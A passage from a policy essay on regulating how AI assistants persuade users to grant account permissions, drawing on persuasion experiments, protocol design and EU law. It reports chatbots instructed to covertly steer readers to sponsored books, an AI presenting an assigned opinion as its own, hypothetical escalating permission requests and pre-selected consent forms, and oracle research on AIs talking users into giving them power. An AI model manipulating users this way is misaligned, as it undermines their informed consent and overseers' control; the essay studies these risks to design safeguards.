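- Probability of guilt, given incriminating evidence = 30 / (30 + 30) = 50 percent.

The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

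The prosecutor can't push the conviction rate above 60 percent. The judge's estimates of the probability of guilt after the investigation must average 30 percent, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate, she should have raised it already. Suppose she convicts a share *q* of defendants. Each of them must be at least 50 percent likely to be guilty, so *q* × 0.5 can't exceed 0.3, and *q* can't exceed 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit when the evidence makes each convicted defendant exactly 50 percent likely to be guilty and everyone the judge acquits is certainly innocent.

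The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 of the innocent people, so she is still right in 70 cases.

### The same calculation for Ruth

Suppose that in a new group of 1,000 users, 300 would be better off giving the assistant standing access and 700 would be worse off. None of them knows whether they are among the 300 or the 700. The possible gain and loss are equally large, so each user accepts if access is at least 50 percent likely to suit them.

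The assistant can examine the card statements that users have already shared with it. It could weigh the money that access would have recovered against the risk of unwanted payments. Or it could just look for anything unusual, which it would find for all 300 users who would benefit and for 300 of the 700 who wouldn't.

| What the assistant checks | Users with an encouraging result | Of these, users who would benefit | Users who accept |
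|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 0 |
| The full comparison | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Anything unusual | 600 | 300 | 600 |

If Ruth is one of the 600, the assistant tells her truthfully that it has found an unusual charge. She knows how often such charges turn up, concludes that there is an even chance that access would suit her, and accepts.

A perfectly neutral request makes almost no difference here, because the bold "Keep me protected" button would not have influenced a rational user anyway. The firm got its extra 300 acceptances by choosing one check over another before the request appeared.

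The layout could matter only because Ruth's belief is exactly 50 percent, so she has no reason to prefer either answer. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that someone in this position does what the asker wants. If the form led her to refuse when undecided, the firm could use a slightly stricter check that encouraged 290 of the 700 users whom access doesn't suit, instead of 300. Access would then be 51 percent likely to suit a user with an encouraging result, and 590 users would accept, only 10 fewer than before.

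A rule that made people demand stronger evidence would do more. If users accepted only when access was at least 75 percent likely to suit them, the highest possible acceptance rate would be 0.3/0.75, or 40 percent. A fixed request protects a rational user through the facts it contains. If the sentence about making payments without asking lowered everyone's starting belief from 30 to 20 percent, the limit would fall from 60 percent to 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent.

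### If the assistant can hide results or lie

The prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows the result, then reports the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he does equally well if he may stay silent about the result, as long as he can't fake evidence and the judge knows which investigation he ran. She would treat his silence as bad news.

Ruth usually won't know which checks the assistant ran. Suppose it runs five independent checks, each as likely to mislead as the search for anything unusual, and mentions only one that came out well. The chance that at least one of the five encourages a user who wouldn't benefit is 1 − (4/7)⁵, or 94 percent. About 657 of the 700 users who wouldn't benefit would then hear an encouraging result, along with all 300 who would. If they all believed the assistant had run only that check, about 957 would accept. A user who knew about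 the other four would see that access was only 31 percent likely to suit her, and would refuse.

If the assistant could say anything, a rational Ruth would ignore it. The assistant would send any message that persuaded her to every user, so she would learn nothing from it about her own case. She would keep her starting belief of 30 percent and refuse. Between these extremes, an asker with some credibility keeps some influence. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose reports affect how much a firm invests. When the bank is weaker, the firm no longer takes its messages at face value, and they persuade it less.

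Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would gain the asker more than their model allows, so an assistant could get at most 60 percent acceptance from rational users, whatever it said. The 957 acceptances are possible only because the users in that case misjudge what they have heard.

The model also assumes that both sides can list the possible states of the world and assign probabilities to them. An economist started a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, after reading about the dangers of persuasive AI, and one contributor there doubts that anyone could list those states in most real cases. Ruth doesn't know what share of users benefit from standing access, let alone how often an unusual charge turns up for the rest. The calculation shows that honest persuasion can work on an ideal listener, but only experiments can show how well persuasion works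 on real people.

### Selling sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from 5,495 Kindle titles. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. They used either a search engine or a chatbot running on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would choose one 20 percent of the time.

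The shop had five versions. In two, the sponsored books came first, either in the search results or in the chatbot's row of recommendations, with their ordinary catalogue descriptions. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one of these, they also warned participants in advance and put a "Sponsored" label on the books. In another, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

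| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in the share keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4 percent | 2.9 percent | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8 percent | 3.6 percent | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2 percent | 17.9 percent | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5 percent | 35.1 percent | −5.0 points |
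| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7 percent | 9.5 percent | about −5 points |

Placing sponsored books first in the chat raised their share about seven points above the 20 percent expected by chance. Persuasion added another 34 points. Results were similar for all five models. The choice rates have margins of error of four to five points.

A participant's detection score is the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these zeros account for most of the low scores. In the version with open persuasion, only 22 percent of participants noticed any bias, but those who did usually named the right books. The low score in the version with labels is harder to interpret, because a participant could read "Sponsored" beside a book without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased.

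The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. With open persuasion, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They praised sponsored books lavishly and linked them to the reader's tastes, while describing the others flatly or with caveats. Outright false claims were rare. Caveats about unsponsored books predicted that the reader would choose a sponsored one better than any other tactic did, followed by flat descriptions. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so some may have appeared in conversations where the reader was already leaning toward a sponsored book.

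Chatbots that had to hide their aim used these tactics less. The gap in length fell to 29 words, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. Having to look impartial therefore makes the asker less persuasive, though even these chatbots led far more people to choose sponsored books than placement alone did.

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear difference between versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the versions with persuasion, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book changed their minds.

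Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because participants kept a book they had been talked into as often as one they had found themselves. But about two-thirds of participants in every version took a dollar over their book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about their choice. The second offer also didn't let participants swap books, so someone who realised that the chatbot had steered her away from a better novel could only keep the one she had or take the dollar.

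The experiment supports the suspicion that rules about order don't limit an AI's main source of influence. It doesn't test such rules directly, because participants chose within the chat rather than on a separate, neutral screen. To test one, researchers could let the chatbot persuade people as before, then show the recommended books in random order with their catalogue descriptions. The further sponsored choices fell from 61 percent toward 27, the more of the persuasion the neutral screen would have undone. People might also consider decisions about email and money more carefully than the choice of a free novel, so the results may not carry over.

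### An AI with an assigned opinion

One experiment ended with a question that meets most of the usual standards of neutrality. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and participants saw them in random order, each with a case for and against investing. They then discussed their ranking with an AI and ranked the companies again. They were told that it was equally acceptable to keep or change their first answers.

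The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, presented a ranking as its own judgment, but the researchers had assigned that ranking by cycling through all six possible ones. The AI could use only evidence that participants had already seen. It was not allowed to ask them to change their ranking, and it had to remind them periodically that the decision was theirs.

For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to details such as their age, job, income and values. It might tell someone, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". In this group, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent of the others, and they moved further toward the AI's assigned ranking. They knew the AI had tailored its arguments and said it had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as any more correct or trustworthy. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had a smaller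 effect, which could be due to chance.

The second ranking resembles a regulated request in several ways. The AI had no control over the form, everyone saw arguments on both sides, and no option had a privileged place. The AI's tailoring still changed many people's answers without adding any facts about the companies. Everyone answered the same neutral question, so the experiment can't show whether a slanted one would have moved them further. The conversation transcript also stayed on the screen while they answered. A regulated request could appear on a separate screen, which might weaken the effect.

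An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment experience were easier to persuade. If that holds more widely, Ruth is at a disadvantage because she has no experience with standing access. Her assistant also has more information about her life than these participants gave in a questionnaire.

### AI against expert persuaders

The banks, publishers and recruiters that kept control of the conversation had to rely on human staff or fixed text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders ranging from members of the public to champion debaters. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

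In three of the experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of human persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
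|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost to it by about four points.

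In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

In all four experiments, the researchers wrote the final question and asked it the same way whether a human or an AI had done the persuading. The differences between humans and AI must therefore come from the conversations. Under a neutral presentation rule, an AI firm would similarly have no control over the question but full control over what its AI said beforehand. The participants also had no reason to trust their partner, whereas Ruth's assistant has just saved her money.

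The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Conversations with the AI contained about 37 checkable claims, and persuaders who made more such claims generally changed more minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was wrong.

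### A friendly voice or a second opinion

An assistant can also influence people without changing its facts. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) gave five AI characters the same information about packaging and waste. Four were talking avatars: a beluga whale, an ordinary woman, and likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. The fifth was a text chatbot. After a conversation of at least five minutes, people who had talked with any of the avatars chose more sustainable products in a simulated shop than people who had no conversation or who had used the chatbot, which had almost no effect.

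Unlike the chatbot, the avatars had faces and spoke, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a face from the effect of speech. Participants also didn't buy anything. But a rule that controls only the text of a request would treat a typed conversation the same as a spoken one with a friendly face.

A persuasive AI can also add a second AI that appears to be another listener. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Some of them shared the conversation with a second AI, called Yuu, which began by raising doubts. When Yuu was persuaded halfway through, people's attitudes shifted more than when they talked with the persuader alone. The shift was largest if they had chatted with Yuu beforehand. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, their attitudes shifted less. Ruth's assistant could bring in a "security agent"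 that asks one sceptical question and then says it is satisfied.

Other changes of manner have had weaker effects. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 360 people one of eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. These combinations changed how people felt about the chatbot but not their decisions about donating. People who met a pessimistic chatbot trusted it less, yet tended to give more. How much users say they trust an assistant is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences them, as it was in the experiment with the drug companies.

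### Warnings, delays and shorter messages

An on-screen disclosure is the easiest remedy to add to a neutral request, but the evidence that it works is weak. In the bookshop experiment, the advance warning and the labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points. The margin of error is about seven points, so this result could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as 12 points. The researchers also ran the version with labels a few weeks after the one without them, using different participants, which makes the comparison less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labelling messages as written by AI has not made them less persuasive.

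The timing of a warning may matter. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation, but complied less after a warning that appeared just in time. A warning during a conversation can identify the particular persuasive remark, whereas a label beside a book discloses that someone paid for its place. A system would first have to recognise the remark to give such a warning.

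Slowing the AI down has better support. In one version of the debating experiment, the researchers kept the AI's messages to about the same length as the debaters' and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which removed its lead over the coached debaters. It made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and people felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. It was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Because the researchers limited both speed and length, the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

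The effect weakened much further over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those whose opinions they measured again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

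A permission stays in force until someone withdraws it, even if the opinion behind it has faded unnoticed. If Ruth grants standing access at the end of a persuasive conversation, the assistant may still be reading her email months after she stops finding the arguments convincing. Asking her the neutral question later would avoid this, but waiting five months is impractical, and these results don't show how much of the effect would remain after a day or a week. Persuasion can also last longer than a week. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, a reduction that persisted two months later.

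### When persuasion informs

Persuasion can also do good. In the conspiracy research, people gave up false beliefs because an AI answered their particular reasons for holding them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI that wins arguments by supplying more information could leave citizens better informed, and that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones. AI persuasion should also be compared with what it replaces. Much political campaigning is already selective or misleading, and some of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders.

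The case for conversation is even stronger when someone is asking for consent. Ruth can't make an informed decision about standing access unless somebody explains it, and the assistant can answer questions that no fixed form could anticipate. If she accepts because the assistant can recover charges she would have missed, nothing is wrong with her consent, since she changed her mind after learning more. The ProtecT recruiters did something similar when they corrected the belief that monitoring meant being left to die. A regulator who silenced the assistant to preserve Ruth's first impression would leave her less informed.

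Kamenica and Gentzkow's model supports part of this defence. As a group, users are no worse off with the firm's chosen check than with no check. Without a check, all 1,000 refuse, and 700 of them are right. After the search for anything unusual, 300 users rightly accept and 400 rightly refuse, so 700 are again right. But users can complain that the firm could have run the full comparison, which would have given all 1,000 the right answer, and that it chose the vaguer check because that doubled its acceptances. Compared with no check, the vaguer check also replaces 300 mistaken refusals with 300 mistaken acceptances, which are harder to undo.

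Two of the experiments can separate informing from steering, because the researchers chose what the AI would promote without regard to merit. A computer picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they suited readers no better than the others. If the chatbots had only helped people find books they would like, about a fifth of the books chosen would have been sponsored, not 61 percent. The AI that discussed drug companies defended whichever ranking came next on the researchers' list, so people who moved toward that ranking came no closer, on average, to a better investment. Learning can't explain why participants moved in the direction the researchers had assigned, though some may well have learned something.

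The policy experiments don't allow this separation, because a person who moves toward a policy after hearing 37 claims about it may have good reasons. But persuasion can be defended as information only when the claims are accurate, and these participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

With Ruth's assistant, the firm's and the user's interests sometimes coincide, since access suits some people. This makes acceptance rates hard to interpret. Suppose two assistants each raise acceptance of the same neutral request from 30 to 60 percent through what they say beforehand. One corrects a common misunderstanding about how to withdraw access, while the other mentions every charge it has caught and none of the payments it got wrong. Users' answers would look the same in both cases, so someone would have to read the conversations to find the difference.

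## Extending neutral presentation to the conversation

Reading conversations afterwards would come too late for users who had already answered. A regulator could act earlier by giving the assistant prewritten requests, fixing the answers Ruth can choose from, or making the assistant argue both sides. It could also let the assistant talk freely and measure how much this changes people's answers.

### Requests from a template

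Under a template rule, somebody other than the firm writes the request and the assistant only fills in marked slots:

> The assistant is asking for access to **[account]** so that it can **[purpose]**. With this access it can **[powers]** without asking you each time. Access ends on **[date]**.

A separate program can fill in the account, the powers and the date from the permission. The assistant then chooses only the purpose, the template and the timing.

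Suppose the regulator approves eight templates for requests like Ruth's, some brief and some detailed, each with the purpose already filled in. The assistant may send one when she signs up, when she starts a task, when a task needs the access, or with her monthly summary. Eight templates at four possible times give 32 options. Since 32 is 2⁵, the assistant's choice carries 5 bits of information, three from the wording and two from the timing, so five yes/no questions would be enough to identify the choice.

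Free text gives the assistant far more choice. Even if each position in a 50-word message allowed only two sensible words, the assistant could write 2⁵⁰ versions, or more than a quadrillion. That is 50 bits of choice, and real sentences allow many more than two options at each position.

The template's slots can restore some of this freedom. A purpose slot with eight approved phrases adds 3 bits of choice. If the assistant may word the purpose freely, it can write "stop thieves emptying your account", and the rest of the template does little to protect Ruth.

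Research on controlling very capable AI contains a stricter version of the same idea. An oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions, but a clever one could still talk its users into giving it more power. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose its answer from a list that people believe to be safe. If nobody can check every answer, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

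Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how safe messages can add up to an unsafe one. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if its reward depended on what happened later, so Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that its reward depend only on its next answer.

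Ruth's assistant will make more than one request. Two requests from the list of 32 allow 1,024 sequences, and ten allow 2⁵⁰, as many as the free-text message above. The assistant could begin by asking for a harmless permission to read delivery notices, then ask for broader ones. To follow Armstrong and O'Rourke, the firm would have to stop rewarding the assistant for permissions that users grant later, but those permissions bring in the revenue the firm wants.

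A small number of bits doesn't guarantee a small influence either. Choosing between two moments takes a single bit, yet timing alone made a large difference in the simulated browser experiment. With templates, though, the asker writes none of the 32 messages, and a regulator can test all of them.

Slots for predictions need particular care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with enough freedom over its phrasing may choose wording that makes its prediction come true. A slot such as "[number] percent of users like you will accept" would give the assistant that opportunity, because a high number might persuade people to accept.

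The rule is hardest to apply when a request fits no template. Suppose the firm lets its assistant negotiate refunds with shops' AI agents, which involves sending them Ruth's purchase history. If the rule blocks the request until the regulator writes a new template, she may wait months for a useful service. If the assistant uses the nearest existing template, she may agree to let it "read purchase emails" without learning that it will pass them on. An "other" template with a free-text slot solves both problems, but the firm then benefits from labelling as many requests as possible "other". The regulator could limit that template to one action at a time and count how often each firm uses it.

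Templates also can't cover every question a user might ask. If Ruth asks whether the assistant might pay someone by mistake, the assistant chooses its own wording unless the regulator has approved an answer to that question.

### Fixed answers to a free message

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, specifies the possible answers to a request but lets the asker write the message. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits in July, so its rules about requests reach many agents.

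In the standard's vocabulary, a server is a program that offers a tool, such as a payment service, and a client is the part of the AI application that connects to it and shows its requests to the user. The "elicitation" feature lets a server ask the user for something. In the version released on 28 July 2026, it works like this:

1. Ruth, or her assistant, asks the server to do something.
2. The server replies that it needs more input and sends a message, often with a form.
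3. The client shows Ruth the message and tells her which server sent it.
4. Ruth accepts, declines or cancels.
5. The client repeats the original request with her answer attached.

"Decline" means Ruth refused. "Cancel" means she closed the box or pressed Escape without choosing, so the server can't treat her silence as agreement. The Agent Client Protocol, a similar standard for requests from an agent, uses the same three answers. It requires agents to treat any answer they don't recognize as "cancel", so they never take a garbled reply as agreement.

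Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to offer clear ways to decline and cancel, but this is weaker than California's symmetry rule. The standard prescribes no particular interface, so the accept button can be larger and brighter than the others. The server writes the message, the labels and the list of options, and it can select an answer in advance. Clients that support this feature should show that answer already filled in. A server could therefore send Ruth the following form:

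> We stopped a wrongful charge this week. How long should we protect you?
>
> This search only 30 days  (•) Until I turn it off
>
> [ Submit ]  [ Decline ]  [ Cancel ]

The form has the structure specified in the standard. If Ruth presses "Submit" without touching the options, the server records an explicit acceptance with no end date.

The standard also doesn't limit repeated requests. Its current guidance suggests that a server might "offer alternatives" after a decline and "prompt again later" after a cancellation. An app that followed both suggestions could keep asking until Ruth gave in.

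The July version does limit when a server may ask, allowing it only while the server is handling a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this. Model Context Protocol (2026) says that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere", because every prompt traces back to something the user or their agent started. This protects Ruth from unprompted interruptions by an outside server. It does much less to restrain her own assistant, which can choose when to call a tool that triggers the prompt.

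Some of the most sensitive requests don't use the fixed format. A server must not use a form to ask for passwords or payment credentials, and has to send the user to a web page instead. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. Using a web page keeps card numbers away from the AI, but it also lets the server design the whole page where Ruth enters her card details.

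Part of the remedy would be easy to implement because the standard leaves the display to the client. A client could give every button the same size, put the options in random order and ignore the server's pre-selected answers without waiting for a new version of the standard. However, this works only if the company behind the client has no stake in the answer, and a company that runs both the client and the server would be regulating itself.

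### A duty to put both cases

A regulator could let the assistant choose its own words but require it to present the case for refusing as fully as the case for accepting. If it told Ruth how much money access could save her, it would have to describe the risk of unwanted payments in similar detail. An inspector would need a way to score how fully the assistant presents each case, and AI developers have already built such scores for political topics.

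Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay against it. An AI grader checks whether the two responses are equally deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low mark. The grader also records whether each response mentions opposing views and whether the model refused to help. The six models tested scored between 66 and 97 percent for even-handedness.

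OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from several political angles. Its grader checks responses for five faults, including "asymmetric coverage", in which a response emphasizes one legitimate view or leaves others out.

An inspector could adapt these tests by asking Ruth's assistant "Why should I give you access?" and "Why should I refuse?", then comparing the replies. The grader would need checking too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked. If Ruth's assistant answered the second question with "That's a sensible thing to ask, and the choice is yours", a lenient grader could pass the reply even though it gives no reason to refuse.

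An assistant can also give both cases in full and still steer the user by emphasizing one of them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured this in 160 invented scenarios, such as a university describing a course to a prospective student. Each scenario had six true facts, three in favour of the decision and three against. A model summarized them once as neutral decision support and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The facts and their order in the prompt were the same both times.

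The table shows how the goal changed the summaries of three of the 12 models and settings tested, in percentage points.

| Model | Lead of favourable over adverse facts in coverage | Pairs of facts with the favourable one first | Net share of mentions worded to suit the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | +6 | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3 | +9 | +23 |
| DeepSeek v4 with reasoning | 0 | +17 | +30 |

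The goal barely affected which facts the models included, so an inspector checking only for missing facts would have found almost nothing wrong. But the models put favourable facts earlier and changed the wording, which can turn a cost of up to $8,900 into "just $8,900". Nobody made a decision after reading these summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how much such changes matter to people. The models also had no instruction to be balanced once they had a goal, and requiring them to present both cases might reduce the slant.

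Tests on political topics suggest that equal effort and equal wording are separate problems. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored models on how substantively they answered matched requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects, and separately on whether the framing was symmetric. GPT-5.5 scored 76 percent for engagement and 38 percent for symmetric framing, and the other leading models showed a similar gap. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means little by itself, but a model can score well for engagement and poorly for framing. Phan and colleagues point out that each slanted choice may be defensible alone, and that the pattern appears only across many responses. An inspector would therefore need a large sample of conversations, including remarks the assistant volunteered. Anthropic's test covers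 only single replies to short prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that comparing little more than length would miss persuasive word choice.

Training can narrow the gap. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, with rewards for both balanced framing and engagement. Its framing score rose from 21 to 62 percent, and its engagement score rose from 52 to 95 percent. Rewarding balanced framing alone would push a model toward hedging everything. Ruth's assistant would then meet its duty by adding so many reservations to every useful fact that she learned nothing from it.

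The inspector could also ask users whether the conversation was fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a response as neutral if people on both sides of an issue approve of it, and reports that moving from one-sided to balanced answers reduced approval by less than 10 percent. The inspector's survey could likewise include people who accepted the assistant's request and people who refused it. But the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues showed that approval is a poor measure of influence.

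### Testing what the conversation changes

An outcome test measures how the assistant's arguments change people's answers, however those arguments are phrased. The auditor writes a fixed, neutral briefing on standing access. When a request is due, a random draw decides whether the user gets the briefing or the assistant's usual conversation. Both groups then get the same neutral form. The auditor has to count everyone in the draw, including people who leave before they reach the form, because otherwise the groups are no longer alike.

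Suppose 1,000 users get the briefing and 300 accept, while another 1,000 talk with the assistant and 420 accept. The conversation raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four.

The gap alone can't show whether the assistant misled those extra users or informed them. Even a gap of zero proves little, because the conversation might lead 80 users to accept access that doesn't suit them and discourage 80 others who would have benefited, leaving the totals equal.

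More groups would narrow the possibilities. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people gave their opinion of feminism before and after a spoken conversation with an AI. Some talked with an AI that had no assigned position and others with one that held a position on either side. A control group recorded their views without any AI, which separates the AI's effect from the effect of thinking aloud. An auditor could adapt this design for Ruth's assistant:

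| Before the same neutral form, users get | Acceptances per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| The fixed briefing | 300 |
| The assistant, with no goal | 360 |
| The assistant, with the firm's goal | 420 |
| The assistant, with the goal of getting refusals | 270 |

In this example, being able to talk to an assistant without a goal adds 60 acceptances, and giving the assistant the firm's goal adds another 60. The last row shows the result when the asker's interest is reversed, a check introduced earlier as a thought experiment. Reversing the goal changes 150 answers in every 1,000, which is a fair measure of how much the answers depend on who controls the assistant.

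Even the 60 acceptances that come from the firm's goal aren't all due to persuasion. An assistant pursuing that goal may search harder for wrongful charges and find real ones. To separate the effect of persuasion from that of information, the auditor could give every version of the assistant the same list of facts, as Rahman and colleagues did. Any remaining gap in acceptances would come from emphasis, wording or tailoring, but the assistant could no longer look for new facts.

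Alternatively, the auditor could check how the decisions turned out. Suppose that, after a year, 200 of the 360 acceptances in the group without a goal had been good for the user, compared with 210 of the 420 in the group with the firm's goal. The firm's goal would then have led to 10 more good acceptances and 50 more bad ones. The auditor would still have to decide what counts as a good outcome, and the result would arrive a year after those users gave up control of their accounts.

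The test has other drawbacks. Detecting a gap of a few points takes thousands of users, so the test suits a large firm better than a small one. If the regulator sets a limit of, say, five points, a firm can tune its assistant to stay just below it. The firm might also behave well only during the test, so the auditor would have to run the draw at unannounced times and keep the assistant from identifying which users were in it.

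The briefing group could also be useful in training. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when a machine hides its answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened. They tested this with a simple program that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits rose when people read a high prediction. The program learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it gained nothing by influencing events. Similarly, an assistant could predict whether Ruth would accept. A program would hide the prediction, give her the briefing and score the assistant on the prediction's accuracy. Persuading her would earn the assistant nothing, because it would be scored only when she had not read its words. But the firm would have to stop rewarding the assistant for acceptances in all its other training.

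### What the law already covers

Some laws apply to what an assistant says as well as to its buttons. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

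An assistant that invented a fraud to frighten Ruth into handing over her savings could meet all of these conditions. One that mentioned only the charges it had caught probably would not, because a regulator would have to show that true but selective remarks were manipulative and that a few unwanted payments amounted to significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, also should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. An outcome test could help with one condition by showing whether a conversation changes decisions across a group, but it could not show whether it changed Ruth's.

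Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Again, the ban applies only if the system distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This could matter when users who are short of money receive a carefully timed offer.

Ordinary consumer law has a lower threshold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers, including by leaving out important information they need to make a decision about a product. It applies to a chatbot's words as it does to a salesman's, and doesn't require significant harm. But it only sets a minimum for what a business must disclose, and doesn't require the business to argue both sides.

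The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and similar practices online. The Act is not yet law; the Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

Enforcers may also struggle to find out who caused a slant. Camargo shows that a system with a slanted model can produce exactly the same responses as one with a neutral model and a separate layer that adjusts its wording, so no one can tell them apart from the responses alone. An outcome test avoids this problem because it covers the whole product. But if one company trained the model and another runs the assistant, a regulator would need access to the system's internals to decide which company to hold responsible.

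### Before anyone recognizes a request

All four designs apply only once there is a request, so the assistant still decides whether to make one. In the template example, making no request is a 33rd option. An assistant that can predict people's answers might ask only those who are likely to agree, which would give the firm a high acceptance rate whether or not the people it skipped would have benefited. This spares those people a prompt, but someone who would benefit from access and seems hard to persuade may never hear of it.

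A regulator could keep the assistant from choosing when to make a request by having a separate program wait a random number of days after a task before showing it. This would work for standing access, which is seldom urgent, but not for a permission the assistant needs to finish something Ruth has just asked for. An assistant could also describe many requests as urgent to avoid the delay.

Earlier conversations are harder to regulate. Suppose the assistant mentions in March that banks often miss duplicate charges. In April, while helping Ruth with her budget, it adds that it could have caught one sooner with access to her inbox. In June it asks her for standing access using a neutral template. If the duty to present both cases covers only the 30 days before a request, both remarks fall outside it. A duty with no time limit would apply to almost everything the assistant says about money or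 email, and Ruth couldn't get help with a budget without hearing the arguments for and against standing access.

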